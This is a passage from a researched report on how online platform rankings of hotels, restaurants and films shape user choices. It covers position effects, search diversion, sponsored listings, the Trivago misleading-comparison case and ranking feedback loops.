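The published version of *The Power of Rankings* reports an average position effect of $1.92, meaning that users dislike the extra effort of opening a hotel one place further down the list as much as a $1.92 price increase. This figure comes from a model in which users look at the list, judge how good each hotel is likely to be, and open a hotel only if the expected benefit is worth the effort. Ursu estimated how much a higher price puts users off and how much the effort of opening a hotel grows with each place down the list, then compared the two to express the effort in dollars.

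A hotel that drops one place would have to cut its price by more than this amount to win back the lost clicks, because in the model users make the effort every time they open a hotel's page but benefit from a lower price only if they book. The amount also does not measure the revenue the hotel loses by dropping.

In Ursu's 2016 version, the average was $2.64, with a range from $0.84 to $5.09 across four destinations. The earlier estimates that Ursu cites came from lists that were not in random order. Most were higher, from about $3 to $35, but one was only about 25 cents.

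The model also valued the effort of opening any hotel at all at more than $127, which is hard to believe. Ursu attributes this to gaps in the data, such as the small number of searches with more than one click. Using only searches with at least two clicks reduced the estimated cost by as much as 89% but hardly changed the position effect. The $1.92 estimate for the difference between neighbouring positions is therefore more credible than the estimated cost of a click.

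Greminger's working paper *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022, revised March 2026) uses the same data but questions models like Ursu's, in which users see the whole list at once and decide which hotels to open. In Greminger's model, users see only the start of the list and have to scroll to find the rest. Hotels lower in the list get fewer clicks because many users never discover them. Greminger found that this model matched the effect of position on bookings better. It also seems more realistic for phones, which can't show 27 hotels on one screen.

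Greminger also estimated the position effect directly from the random lists. In a list of 26 hotels, moving a hotel from the middle to the top raised its probability of a click by 1.82 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.39%, and its probability of a booking by 0.104 points, compared with an average of 0.27%. Both gains are about 40% of the average. The calculation assumes that each step up the list has the same effect, but Ursu's results show a much steeper decline near the top. Moving from tenth place to first therefore probably has a larger effect than the calculation implies, and moving from 25th to 16th a smaller one.

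Moving up the list helped some hotels much more than others. Greminger compared otherwise similar hotels at the 10th and 90th percentiles of price. Moving up one place raised the cheaper hotel's chance of being clicked by 0.19 percentage points, but the more expensive hotel's by less than 0.07. Their chances of being booked rose by 0.013 and about 0.0025 points, respectively. Hotels that were popular regardless of position also tended to gain more from moving up.

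The examination model predicts that a higher position helps an appealing restaurant more than an unappealing one. If the chance that people examine a restaurant rises from 0.3 to 1.0, its conversion rate rises by 3.5 percentage points when 5% of those who examine it order, but by only 0.7 points when 1% do. A platform therefore can't make an unappealing merchant popular just by listing it first, though even an appealing one may go unnoticed if it is listed last.

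Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian (2026), in *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking*, propose using the position effect to test prices. Customers object when a marketplace charges different people different prices for the same thing, which makes ordinary price experiments difficult. In their design, the marketplace changes the price of some items for everyone, then lists those items first for half of its users and last for the other half. Because people look mostly at the top, the first group responds mainly to the new prices and the second mainly to the old ones. In simulations based on the Expedia data, the design gave more accurate estimates than an ordinary experiment that randomised prices by item. It would be of little use if people read lists to the end. Habibi and colleagues assume that attention declines steeply, so their results are not separate evidence that it does.

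### Being seen and being informed

People are more likely to notice a merchant near the top of the list. They may also take its high position as a sign that the merchant will suit them. These two effects are hard to separate on a delivery app, because a restaurant that moves up the list becomes easier to see and also appears more strongly recommended.

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated them in an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. Films are not an O2O service, so the results are only indirect evidence about restaurants and hotels.

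The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users. For each user, Aridor and colleagues took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three groups of 250, with similar predicted ratings in each:

- The site neither recommended the control films nor asked about them.
- Films in the exposure-only group appeared in regular surveys, which showed the title and poster and asked what rating the user would expect to give.
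- Films in the recommended group could appear in the surveys and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page.

Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Only seeing a film in a survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, while having it recommended raised it by 1.8 points. On these figures, people were about twice as likely to watch a recommended film as one they had only seen in a survey.

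A possible explanation comes from the surveys, in which a recommendation made users more certain about films they had been very unsure about and moved their expected ratings closer to the site's predictions. Recommending a film also raised the probability that a user would open its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while exposure alone made no difference. The 2024 version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, concludes that information mattered more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

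The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of information somewhat. In a survey, people were shown a film's poster and asked to rate the film, with no link to further details. Top picks appeared on the home page, where people were looking for something to watch and could click to learn more. Some of the 1.6-point difference could therefore be due to a better kind of exposure.

Ursu's test with the advertisements suggested that position affects choices through the effort of searching rather than through beliefs about quality. This seems to conflict with the MovieLens results, but the two sites presented their choices differently. MovieLens labelled eight films as its top picks and displayed a predicted rating for each, whereas Expedia ranked hotels without any such personal message. An app that puts "recommended for you" above a row of restaurants is closer to MovieLens in this respect.

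Delivery apps differ from MovieLens in other ways that could weaken the effect. MovieLens sells nothing, so its users have little reason to doubt its motives, while a restaurant may have paid for its place on a delivery app. Many delivery orders are also repeat orders, for which users need little information from the list.

### Search prompts on food-delivery apps

A platform can also influence what people consider before they see a list of merchants, by suggesting what to search for. Zheng, Tong and colleagues tested this in a large randomised experiment on Meituan's food-delivery service (*Priming in Search*). Some users saw a list of popular types of search that Meituan had compiled from other people's queries. A news article about the study, *Popular search prompts helped food delivery customers discover more choices* (Nordqvist, 2026), gives "noodles" and "vegetarian lunch" as examples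 of prompts that could help someone who is hungry but undecided.

Users who saw the list made more broad searches and fewer specific ones. They spent less time composing queries, and their queries were shorter and closer to the suggestions. They then looked at a wider range of products, put more effort into choosing, and bought more. Nordqvist points out that a longer session can be a sign of discovery as well as difficulty. Two of the study's six authors work in Meituan's search and recommendation department, so the study isn't independent of the company.

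In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers studied a system that suggested queries in the search bar of a large food-delivery app in Asia (Zheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Recommending What to Search*). The experiment lasted 30 days and covered more than 58,000 users, according to a summary by Nanyang Technological University (2025). The control group had only the usual auto-completion.

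The suggestions raised purchases by 1–2%. Users also tapped on more merchants, tried more new ones and repeated fewer past purchases, and orders became more evenly spread across sellers. The platform later introduced the system for everyone. These results are stronger evidence of variety than a count of searches, because they include what people bought. They may not apply fully to the Meituan prompts, since a list of what is popular could steer many people towards the same few categories.

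The effects can be much larger in online shopping. A field experiment with 72,587 users of an Asian e-commerce site tested search bars that already contained a keyword. INFORMS's *Prepopulated Search Bars Can Significantly Boost Online Sales, According to Research* reports that trending keywords raised the incidence of purchases by 10.4% compared with an empty bar. Keywords based on products the user had recently viewed raised it by 21%, while niche keywords unrelated to the user's searches had little or no effect. Part of the difference in size may be because people often open a shopping site without intending to buy anything, whereas many who open a delivery app are about to order a meal anyway. The experiments also measured purchases differently.

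The food-delivery experiments show that people can shift between browsing and searching. If a prompt leads someone to search for "noodles" instead of a restaurant's name, they consider more options, but position in the list has more influence on which ones they examine. Neither experiment shuffled the merchants in the results, so it is unclear how many of the extra purchases went to merchants near the top.

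## Whether a profitable ranking is also good for the user

The restaurant a user would most enjoy isn't always the one that earns the platform the most. O2O platforms typically charge the merchant a commission on each order, and many also sell places in the list. A platform may therefore rank merchants to increase its own income, and users would find this hard to detect because they see only the finished list.

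Suppose the platform keeps £2 from each order at restaurant A, £3 from B and £6 from C, and the probabilities of an order are the same as before.

| Restaurant | Probability of an order | Platform's margin per order | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | £2 | £0.12 |
| B | 0.05 | £3 | £0.15 |
| C | 0.03 | £6 | £0.18 |

Ranking by the probability of an order gives A, B, C, while ranking by expected income gives C, B, A. Suppose each probability is the chance that someone who examines a restaurant orders from it, and that everyone examines the first position, 60% the second and 30% the third. Over 1,000 visits, the list A, B, C brings 99 orders and earns the platform £264. The reversed list brings 78 orders, 21% fewer, but earns £306, 16% more.

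The reversal depends on the large gap between the margins. C is half as likely as A to get an order, so it has to earn the platform more than £4 per order to overtake A. If every restaurant paid 20% commission, margins of £2, £3 and £6 would mean average orders of £10, £15 and £30. Margins can also differ because some merchants pay a higher commission rate or buy advertising.

### Why an intermediary might divert search

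Economists call this kind of steering "search diversion". Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, define it as inducing consumers to search more than they would like. Shopping centres do it by placing their most popular stores far apart, so that visitors walk past the others. A delivery app could do it by putting a user's likely favourite in fifth place.

The version published in 2011, *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, sets out two motives. The first is to earn more per visit. Diversion makes the service worse, so fewer people use it, but those who do see more of the merchants that pay well. In the example above, reversing the list is profitable unless it drives away more than about 14% of visits. An early draft by Hagiu and Jullien, *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, found that an intermediary is more likely to degrade its search when it earns more from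 shoppers at a lesser-known store than from shoppers at a popular one. A delivery platform would have this incentive if a famous chain had negotiated a low commission and an unknown restaurant paid the full rate.

The second motive is to influence what the stores do, including what they charge. The list's order affects which customers reach a store. A restaurant shown mainly to people who were looking for it may be able to charge more than one that has to attract people who wanted something else.

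A later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013), found that platforms have weaker incentives to divert search if they charge consumers for access, presumably because people will pay more for a service that finds what they want. Most delivery apps are free to open, although some sell memberships that reduce delivery fees. These results all come from theoretical models, which show when diversion would be profitable but not how common it is.

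### Rankings for revenue that also help users

A platform earns no commission on a restaurant that nobody orders from, so filling the top of the list with unappealing merchants loses it money. In the random Expedia lists, cheaper and more appealing hotels gained the most bookings from moving up. Greminger points out that moving expensive hotels up therefore has two opposing effects on a platform's revenue. It raises the average price of a booking but reduces the number of bookings, because cheaper hotels would have gained more from those places. Whether users and the platform want different lists depends on which effect is larger.

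To compare them, Greminger used the random lists to estimate a model of how people scroll, click and book, then simulated what they would do with other rankings. One ranking, designed to benefit consumers, scores each hotel by how much a user would expect to gain from discovering it. That gain depends on how good the hotel is and on whether its entry in the list would persuade the user to open it, because even an excellent hotel in first place does little good for users who don't click on it.

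Greminger designed a second ranking to maximise revenue. Because there are too many possible lists to compare, the method starts with the consumer ranking and rebuilds it from the bottom. It tries each hotel in last place, keeps the one that leaves total revenue highest, then does the same for the place above. With only five hotels, Greminger could check every possible order, and the method came within 0.62% of the maximum revenue.

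The table shows the simulated changes relative to a random list. The last row gives the benefit to users in dollars, after subtracting the effort of searching.

| | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for consumers | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | +1.40% | +5.88% | +10.54% |
| Number of bookings | +1.83% | +12.09% | +9.78% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.43% | −5.54% | +0.70% |
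| Benefit per user who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

Users who booked got about three-quarters as much benefit from the revenue ranking as from the consumer ranking, which was designed for them. The revenue ranking raised the average price by less than 1%, so most of its extra revenue came from additional bookings. The consumer ranking also brought in more revenue than Expedia's own ranking, even though people booked cheaper hotels. The two goals still conflict somewhat, since switching from the consumer ranking to the revenue ranking would raise the platform's revenue by about 4.4% and cost each user who books about $2.90.

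Earlier studies of the same data found a greater conflict between revenue and benefit to users. Ursu found that ranking hotels by their value to users lowered revenue in three of four destinations. According to Greminger, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* found that a revenue-maximising list made consumers substantially worse off. That paper also found that a platform helps users most by promoting "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look in the list.

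Greminger attributes the disagreement to the earlier models, which underestimate how much bookings fall at lower positions in the list. They therefore underestimate how many bookings a platform loses by ranking an unappealing hotel near the top. One such model matched the fall in clicks better than Greminger's did, but revenue depends on bookings, so there is good reason to prefer Greminger's estimates.

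### What the result assumes

Greminger assumes that the platform takes the same percentage of every booking and sells no places in the list. Under these assumptions, restaurant C earns the platform £6 because its meals are expensive, and the high price also puts customers off, which limits how far a revenue ranking can favour it. If C instead earned the platform £6 by paying a higher commission on meals that cost the same as A's, customers wouldn't see the difference, and their behaviour wouldn't discourage the platform from promoting it. Greminger notes that the conflict would then depend on how good the better-paying products are for users.

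The simulations also keep hotel prices fixed, although merchants may respond to a new ranking. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* studied sellers that use software to set prices. When each user's list follows that user's tastes, cutting a price does less to improve a seller's position, which weakens the incentive to cut prices. Personalised ranking can therefore lead to higher prices while helping people find products they like. Restaurants probably change menus less often than hotels change room rates, but they can respond over months.

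The comparison with Expedia's ranking probably overstates the advantage of the new ones, because Greminger designed them using the same model that simulated the users, whereas Expedia had designed its ranking for real people. The data are from 2012 and 2013 and cover only hotels. The finding that the two goals largely align is more convincing than the exact gains over Expedia. That finding also held whether or not the simulated users realised that the ranking had changed, which addresses the concern that a platform could exploit people who don't know how it ranks.

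Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov's *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and the others a single list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings searched more and bought more. Donnelly and colleagues inferred the retailer's goals from these rankings. They found that its algorithm gave weight to profit, but that customers were still substantially better off than with the bestseller list. They suggest that retailers have an incentive to serve customers well to keep them.

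A bestseller list is easy to beat because it ignores individual tastes. The experiment shows that a personalised ranking with some weight on profit can be better for customers than no personalisation. Customers might have gained still more from a personalised ranking with no weight on profit.

In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) estimated a gap of this kind for films. In a six-month experiment with more than 600,000 households, a telecommunications company randomly varied the prices of the films it recommended and their positions on the television screen. People read the screen from left to right, and they were less sensitive to the price of films on the left. A company that knows this can put its more profitable films there.

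A ranking designed for profit can be better for users than a crude one but worse than the ranking that would benefit them most. In simulations based on the results, the most profitable arrangement gave consumers 8.44% less benefit than the best arrangement for them, and the loss reached 28.7% for some sets of films. The profitable arrangement was still no worse for consumers than several recommendation methods that companies commonly use, which agrees with the results from Expedia and the online retailer.

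### Sponsored listings

Platforms usually sell sponsored listings in automatic auctions. A merchant typically bids the most it will pay for a click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the probability of a click to estimate the advertising income from showing that listing. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.20 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.10 for C. If A bids 30p, B 20p and C 80p, the expected advertising income per impression is 6p, 5p and 8p, so C wins.

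Under a first-price rule, C pays its full bid of 80p for each click. Under another common rule, it pays 60p, just enough to match the runner-up. Since 30% of the people who click on C place an order, C spends an average of £2 on advertising per order under the second rule, in addition to its commission.

The platform also has to combine the winners with the organic listings. It can reserve certain places for the winners, as Expedia did, or add the expected advertising income to a merchant's score, so that paid and organic listings compete for the same places.

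O2O platforms account for only part of the business of selling places in search results. *Search Platforms* (Janssen, Jungbauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that search advertising, which includes Google and Amazon as well as Booking.com and TripAdvisor, will reach about $330 billion worldwide by 2026.

Janssen and colleagues model a list with one sponsored place and many organic ones, on a platform that can estimate how well each merchant suits the user. If there are many merchants, the platform earns the most by giving the sponsored place to the best match and making the organic places less informative, for example by shuffling them. This is a different problem from the obvious objection to sponsored listings, which is that a bad merchant can buy its way to the top.

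The sponsored place goes to the best match because merchants bid more for a place when winning it is likely to lead to a sale. The platform makes the organic places less informative to discourage users from looking past the advertisement. Suppose a meal from the sponsored restaurant is worth £5 to a user, and examining another restaurant takes effort worth 60p. If the organic list is sorted and the next restaurant's meal is worth £6, the user gains £1 by looking, so they continue. If the list is shuffled and the next meal is equally likely to be worth £6 or £3, the expected gain is only 50p, so the user orders from the sponsored restaurant.

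Shuffling also raises commission income, because users who reject the sponsored merchant look through more of the organic ones and are more likely to buy something. But if the list becomes too uninformative, they leave. A platform whose users have good alternatives therefore has to put better matches near the top, though it may still shuffle those matches. When prices differ, it favours the more expensive merchants among these matches because they bring larger commissions.

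Users in this model settle for worse matches and spend more effort searching than they would with a properly sorted list. But a law that banned only the sponsored place could make them even worse off. They would lose the most informative place in the list, and the platform would still shuffle the rest to earn commissions.

In the model, users understand how the platform ranks merchants but know nothing about a merchant until they examine it. This assumption fits a traveller booking a hotel in a new city better than someone ordering lunch near the office. Janssen and colleagues show with examples that neither result necessarily holds when there are only a few merchants.

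There is some evidence that sponsored places carry useful information. Janssen and colleagues cite Sahni and Nair's field experiment on restaurant search in 13 Asian cities, in which users called a restaurant significantly more often when it had a sponsored position. This result fits the prediction about the sponsored place but doesn't show that platforms make organic places less informative.

*Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* describes an experiment in which an unnamed e-commerce site hid all sponsored search listings from 3% of its visitors. A comparison with other visitors showed that the advertisements took sales from organic listings and reduced total purchases. The site still profited because its advertising revenue exceeded the commissions it lost.

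Fewer purchases suggest that the advertisements made it harder for some people to find something they wanted. Greminger's simulations couldn't detect this kind of conflict because they left out sponsored places. The effect could be quite different in size on a delivery app. Someone who opens a shopping site may leave without buying, but a hungry person is more likely to order something anyway, so a worse list might change what people eat more than how many of them order.

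### The Trivago case

Trivago is a website that compares the prices different booking sites charge for the same hotel. In August 2018, Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took it to court over its Australian site. The evidence appears in two Federal Court of Australia judgments. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) addresses whether Trivago had broken the law, and *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) addresses the penalty. Both judgments cover December 2016 to September 2019.

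Trivago advertised on television that it made it easy to "find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site showed one booking site's offer in large green text with a button marked "View Deal". Three other offers appeared in smaller type, and users had to click "More Deals" to see the rest. A higher price appeared in red above the green one and was crossed out for part of the period. The ACCC's case concerned which offer Trivago highlighted for each hotel, not the order of the hotels.

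Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on their offer, even if the user didn't book. Each site bid the fee it was willing to pay, and Trivago didn't show offers with bids below a minimum. An algorithm then gave each remaining offer a score based on its price, the fee and other data, and highlighted the offer with the highest score.

The two sides' experts disagreed about how much the fee mattered. The ACCC's expert built a model to predict which offer would win, and found that the fee accounted for 53–59% of the result and the room price for no more than 1%. Trivago's expert analysed the scoring formula itself and put the price at 46–60% and the fee at 34–45%. He argued that the formula favoured low prices so strongly that the leading offers had similar prices, and the fee then decided between them. For example, if three sites offer a room for $200, $202 and $260, price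 rules out the third offer, but Trivago may highlight the room at $202 if the second site pays a higher fee than the first. The fee would then be more useful for predicting the winner, even though price had done more to limit the choice.

The experts agreed that in about two-thirds of listings, the algorithm highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one. It didn't check whether the more expensive offer included breakfast or free cancellation, which might have made it better value. HWL Ebsworth's *Major ACCC win Federal Court rules Trivago mislead customers*, a law firm's note on the case, quotes the judge's finding that the algorithm "did not use non-price attributes of the offers".

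Australian users made about 111 million clicks on offers during the period, and 93% of these were on the highlighted offer. About 57 million clicks went to highlighted offers that weren't the cheapest. The 93% figure doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the highlighted offer was sometimes also the cheapest.

Trivago earned about A$92 million from clicks on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest, excluding clicks on its map. If people had clicked on the cheapest offers instead, it would have earned A$53–58 million less. Both sides estimated that users had paid about A$37 million more for their rooms than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. The estimate is imprecise because Trivago could track bookings on only some sites and had no reliable record of room types or extras.

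In January 2020, the court found that Trivago had misled consumers in several ways:

- It had claimed that the site would quickly and easily identify the cheapest rates, which Trivago admitted was misleading.
- It had presented highlighted offers as the cheapest or as better in some other way, when many were neither.
- It had displayed the red prices as comparisons for the same type of room, when some were for a more expensive type.
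- Until July 2018, it had led people to believe that it provided an impartial price comparison.

The Full Federal Court dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020, as the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* recounts. The ACCC sought a penalty of at least A$90 million, while Trivago argued for no more than A$15 million. In April 2022, the court set it at A$44.7 million. It also ordered Trivago to pay the ACCC's costs and, for five years, not to present highlighted offers as the cheapest or most attractive when they weren't. Under the order, Trivago could still charge for clicks and take the fees into account, as long as it didn't mislead people about the result.

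### When the risk of losing users restrains a platform

Competition did not protect Trivago's users. The Federal Court of Australia accepted that the company had always operated in a highly competitive industry, with rivals including Google, TripAdvisor, Kayak and the booking sites. From 2017 to 2019, Trivago spent about three-quarters of its Australian revenue on advertising and kept only about 3% as profit. Competition kept its profits low, but users who didn't know a cheaper offer was one click away had no reason to leave. The money Trivago made by highlighting expensive offers helped pay for advertisements that brought in more users.

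Making a list worse is riskier for a platform when users can see the change. When Uber Eats filled its homepage with expensive restaurants in a test, customers could see the difference and respond within days by searching more or not coming back. It would be much harder for them to notice that a restaurant paying a higher commission had moved from sixth place to second if the restaurant's food and prices were ordinary.

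Frequent use helps people learn how far to trust a ranking. In the film experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that people were less sensitive to price for prominent films, but that this effect weakened over time, apparently because people learned that a prominent place didn't guarantee a good film. Someone who orders dinner every week has similar opportunities to learn, whereas someone who books a hotel once a year has few. Even a frequent user may not discover a restaurant that the app ranks too low, because finding it would take the searching that the list was supposed to save.

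Whether a profitable ranking is good for users also depends on their alternatives. In the model by Janssen and colleagues, the platform provides a more informative list when users have better alternatives. In food delivery, users can switch to a rival app, order directly from the restaurant or cook at home. An app has more power over users in a town where many restaurants use no other app. Memberships give the platform a reason to keep members satisfied so that they renew, but members who have already paid for cheaper delivery may put up with a worse list until then.

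Finally, the platform has to measure how many visits it loses, which takes longer than measuring the gain. Income per visit rises as soon as the platform promotes merchants with high margins, while disappointed customers may take months to leave. A two-week test of the reversed list C, B, A could show a 16% gain in income even if the list would eventually reduce visits by a fifth. The four-week test at Uber Eats was long enough to detect a quick reaction, but not a gradual decline in a customer's use of the app until they stopped.

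## How past orders and fake reviews feed back into the ranking

An O2O platform trains its ranking model on orders that its earlier lists helped produce. A merchant near the top gets more orders because more people look at it. The model treats those orders as a sign that people like the merchant, so the merchant stays near the top. This feedback loop can occur without any cheating. The merchant may deserve its place, but no one can tell from its orders alone.

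If only 30% of users examine a restaurant, its conversion rate can be 3%, against 5% for the restaurant at the top, even when users who examine it are twice as likely to order as those who examine the top one. A model trained on conversion rates keeps the weaker restaurant on top. The next day's data show the same pattern, so adding them reinforces the wrong ranking.

### Uber Eats' corrected model

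Uber suspected such a loop after it shuffled its feeds and found the position effect. If a platform knew how often people examined each position, it could divide each restaurant's observed rate by that frequency. A 3% rate in a position examined 30% of the time would become 10%, which would put the better restaurant first. But the platform can't observe which positions people examine, and the position effect varies with the device and the layout of the feed.

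Uber first tried training only on the shuffled feeds, weighting past impressions to offset their positions, and giving the model the position as an extra input. It then built a model from two neural networks trained together. One estimates how position and layout affect the chance that the user examines a store, and the other estimates how likely the user is to order after examining it. The model adds the two outputs and converts the sum into the probability of an order. Because orders are rare, this works almost like multiplying the user's preference by a factor for position. Uber trains the model on ordinary impressions, each labeled by whether it led to an order. When the app ranks stores, it uses only the second network.

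In the data, good stores usually appear in good positions. If the first network received enough information about the stores, it could attribute a store's appeal to its position, which would make the second network's estimates worse. Uber therefore kept the first network much simpler than the second, restricted what it could learn, and gave the inputs that mainly concern position only to it.

On shuffled feeds, the new model's estimates of preference were unrelated to where a store had appeared, while the old model's were higher for stores that had been near the top. In a live test against the old model, the new one led users to order more from the home feed and search less. Orders per user also rose, so the extra feed orders didn't all come from search. Uber then introduced the model for everyone but didn't publish the size of these gains.

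The correction adjusts for the positions in which a store has appeared, so it cannot account for stores that the platform never shows. Uber lists this selection bias among the problems it still has to solve. Its earlier MOHR system helps by adding a bonus for uncertainty, which gives rarely shown restaurants some impressions. Wolt gives extra weight to first-time orders to counter a related loop, in which customers keep seeing the stores they already use.

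### Huang's model of a shrinking choice

The loop could also affect how many merchants people compare. Huang (2021), in *Search Algorithm and Sales on Online Platforms*, models a user who looks at the platform *K* times. Each look lands on a store with a probability equal to that store's share, *s*, and the shares of all stores add up to 1. A store enters the user's consideration set if at least one look lands on it:

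P(considered) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K*

Suppose there are ten stores and the user looks five times. If the shares are equal, the probability that the user considers a given store is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the user considers 4.1 stores on average. The average is below five because the user sometimes looks at the same store more than once.

If the platform makes one store ten times as likely to be seen as each of the others, its share is 10/19 and every other store's is 1/19. The user has a 98% chance of considering the favoured store, while the chance for each of the others falls to 24%. The user now considers only 3.1 stores on average.

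Stores in this model set their prices knowing roughly how many rivals each customer will compare them with. With fewer rivals, they charge more and keep a larger part of the benefit from each sale. Huang shows that equal shares are therefore best for customers, while unequal shares raise the stores' profits. But this proof applies when the platform favours stores regardless of how good they are. Total welfare rises if the platform favours the most efficient store and falls if it favours the least efficient. The model therefore doesn't justify shuffling restaurants when the platform can tell which are more efficient.

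The consideration set shrinks in this model only because users see the same store more than once. In a list that shows each store once, someone who examines five entries considers five stores, whatever the order. The argument fits best when a list includes several branches of a chain or shows a merchant in both a sponsored and an organic place. Huang and Xie's revision of the study, *Search Algorithm, Repetitive Information, and Sales on Online Platforms* (2021), focuses on this repetition. A trial search on Meituan in June 2021 showed some chains several times among the first 18 results. In the model, if the platform is not allowed to repeat a seller, users consider exactly *K* stores and prices are even lower than under equal shares. Huang and Xie recommend that regulators consider restricting repeated listings, which would still let platforms put the best match first.

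### What the Beijing data show

Huang collected data on 102,037 store listings near Beijing's 296 subway stations in August 2018. The listings came from Meituan, Ele.me and Baidu's delivery service, and a restaurant on all three counted as three stores. A program recorded each store's position in the default, unpersonalised list at 30 random times. The average store had revenue of 10,289 yuan a month on its platform. Restaurant brands with at least ten listings made up 3.5% of all brands but earned 56% of the revenue.

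Stores with more reviews and higher revenue tended to rank higher on all three platforms, as one would expect from the feedback loop. Chains had a further advantage over stores with similar ratings, reviews and revenue. Stores whose brand had 100 more listings on the platform ranked about 25 places higher on Baidu, 7 on Ele.me and 3 on Meituan. The average position was around 200, so this advantage was very small on Meituan, which had two-thirds of the revenue. It reversed there in a second calculation that also counted the brand's listings on the other platforms. Chains may still have ranked well on Meituan because of their sales and reviews.

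The best-known result is that a store loses more than 20 yuan a month, about 0.2% of average revenue, for each place further down the list. The estimate assumes that every place matters equally, although Huang notes that the difference between positions 1 and 10 may be much larger than that between 101 and 110. It also depends heavily on the method, as these estimates of the monthly loss per place show.

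| Method | Basic comparison | Also controlling for delivery fee, time and minimum order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 29 yuan | 25 yuan |
| Last month's position as an instrument | 10 yuan | 4 yuan |
| Last month's position and the brand's position elsewhere as instruments | 34 yuan | 22 yuan |

A plain regression can't separate the effect of a store's position on its revenue from the effect of revenue on position. An instrument is meant to solve this. It is a variable related to the store's position but with no other connection to its revenue, so any link between the instrument and revenue must run through position.

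Neither of Huang's instruments clearly meets this condition. The first is the store's own earlier rank. A store that ranked high in July probably got more orders that month, and some of those customers came back in August or left reviews that attracted others. Good management would also have raised both the store's rank in July and its sales in August. The second instrument is the rank of the brand's stores in other markets. A famous chain can rank high and sell well everywhere because people know its name.

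The second instrument also excludes restaurants with only one listing, which reduces the sample in the fuller comparison from 77,310 stores to 52,793. The jump from 4 yuan to 22 could therefore come from the different mix of restaurants, the popularity of brands, or both. Huang and Xie dropped the instruments and reported about 25 yuan from a plain regression. The data are good evidence that high positions and high revenue go together in Beijing, but they don't show how much revenue a higher position causes.

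Huang also describes the loss as similar in scale to the $1.92 position effect on Expedia, and Huang and Xie repeat the comparison. But the two figures measure different things. The 22 yuan, then worth about $3, is the revenue a restaurant lost over a month from all its customers, while the $1.92 is a single traveller's extra effort, expressed as a price increase.

To study concentration, Huang divided the data into 7,442 markets, each a combination of location, food category and platform. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where all stores have the same revenue, to 1, where one store has nearly all the revenue. It averaged 0.64 for revenue, and the top fifth of stores took 69% of sales. Markets where the Gini coefficient for positions was 0.1 higher had a revenue Gini about 0.05 higher. Their average prices were also about 6 to 8 yuan higher, on a mean of 62 yuan.

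This pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if a few very popular restaurants earned most of the money and the platform ranked them first for that reason. Another weakness of the price result is that Huang's introduction says markets with more large chains have higher average prices, but the regressions show slightly lower prices in those markets after controlling for the inequality of positions.

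Reviews may make sales less concentrated. Sales were more evenly spread in markets with more reviews, and Meituan, which had about ten times as many ratings as Ele.me, had the least concentrated sales. Huang suggests that reviews help people judge small independent restaurants, so they rely less on brand names. But the platforms differed in many other ways, so reviews may not explain the difference in concentration.

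### More variety for each person, less overall

A recommended list can introduce each person to new merchants while concentrating total sales on fewer of them. If ten people who each go to a different café all try the same popular one, each visits a new place, but the popular café's share grows. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* showed in theory that recommendations could have both effects at once.

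Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this with a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer, covering 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Some users saw "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations, some saw recommendations based on what people had viewed, and others saw none. Recommendations made total sales less diverse across a wide range of product categories, and those based on purchases had the larger effect. The variety of products each person bought could stay the same or even rise, because people explored new kinds of product. Total diversity still fell because similar people explored the same kinds.

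Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more. Suppose recommendations raise sales of niche products from 100 to 110 and sales of popular ones from 1,000 to 1,200. The niche products' share of sales falls from 9.1% to 8.4%, although their sellers are better off. For a small restaurant with fixed costs, the number of orders may matter more than market share.

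This experiment is stronger evidence than Huang's regressions because the retailer randomly chose who saw recommendations. But the result depends on the system's design. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a field experiment on the music service Spotify, found the opposite pattern, with less variety for each listener but more overall, according to a later summary by urban researchers. In the earlier experiment on a food-delivery app, suggested queries also spread orders more evenly across sellers.

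Experiments of this kind may also miss part of the feedback loop. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) that a control group is never fully isolated, because the choices of people who see recommendations affect everyone else. If both groups' orders train the same model, a merchant that gains orders in one group can also rise in the other group's list.

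### Simulations of restaurants in cities

Simulations can run the feedback loop for longer and compare the outcome with one in which the model is never retrained on choices it influenced. *The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) used records of visits in New York and Tokyo. On each trip, a simulated person looking for a type of place, such as a bar, either followed a recommendation or chose alone. Those who chose alone sometimes returned to a familiar place and sometimes explored. The system regularly retrained on the resulting visits. Individuals visited a greater variety of places, but visits overall became more concentrated because much of the added variety came from places that were already popular.

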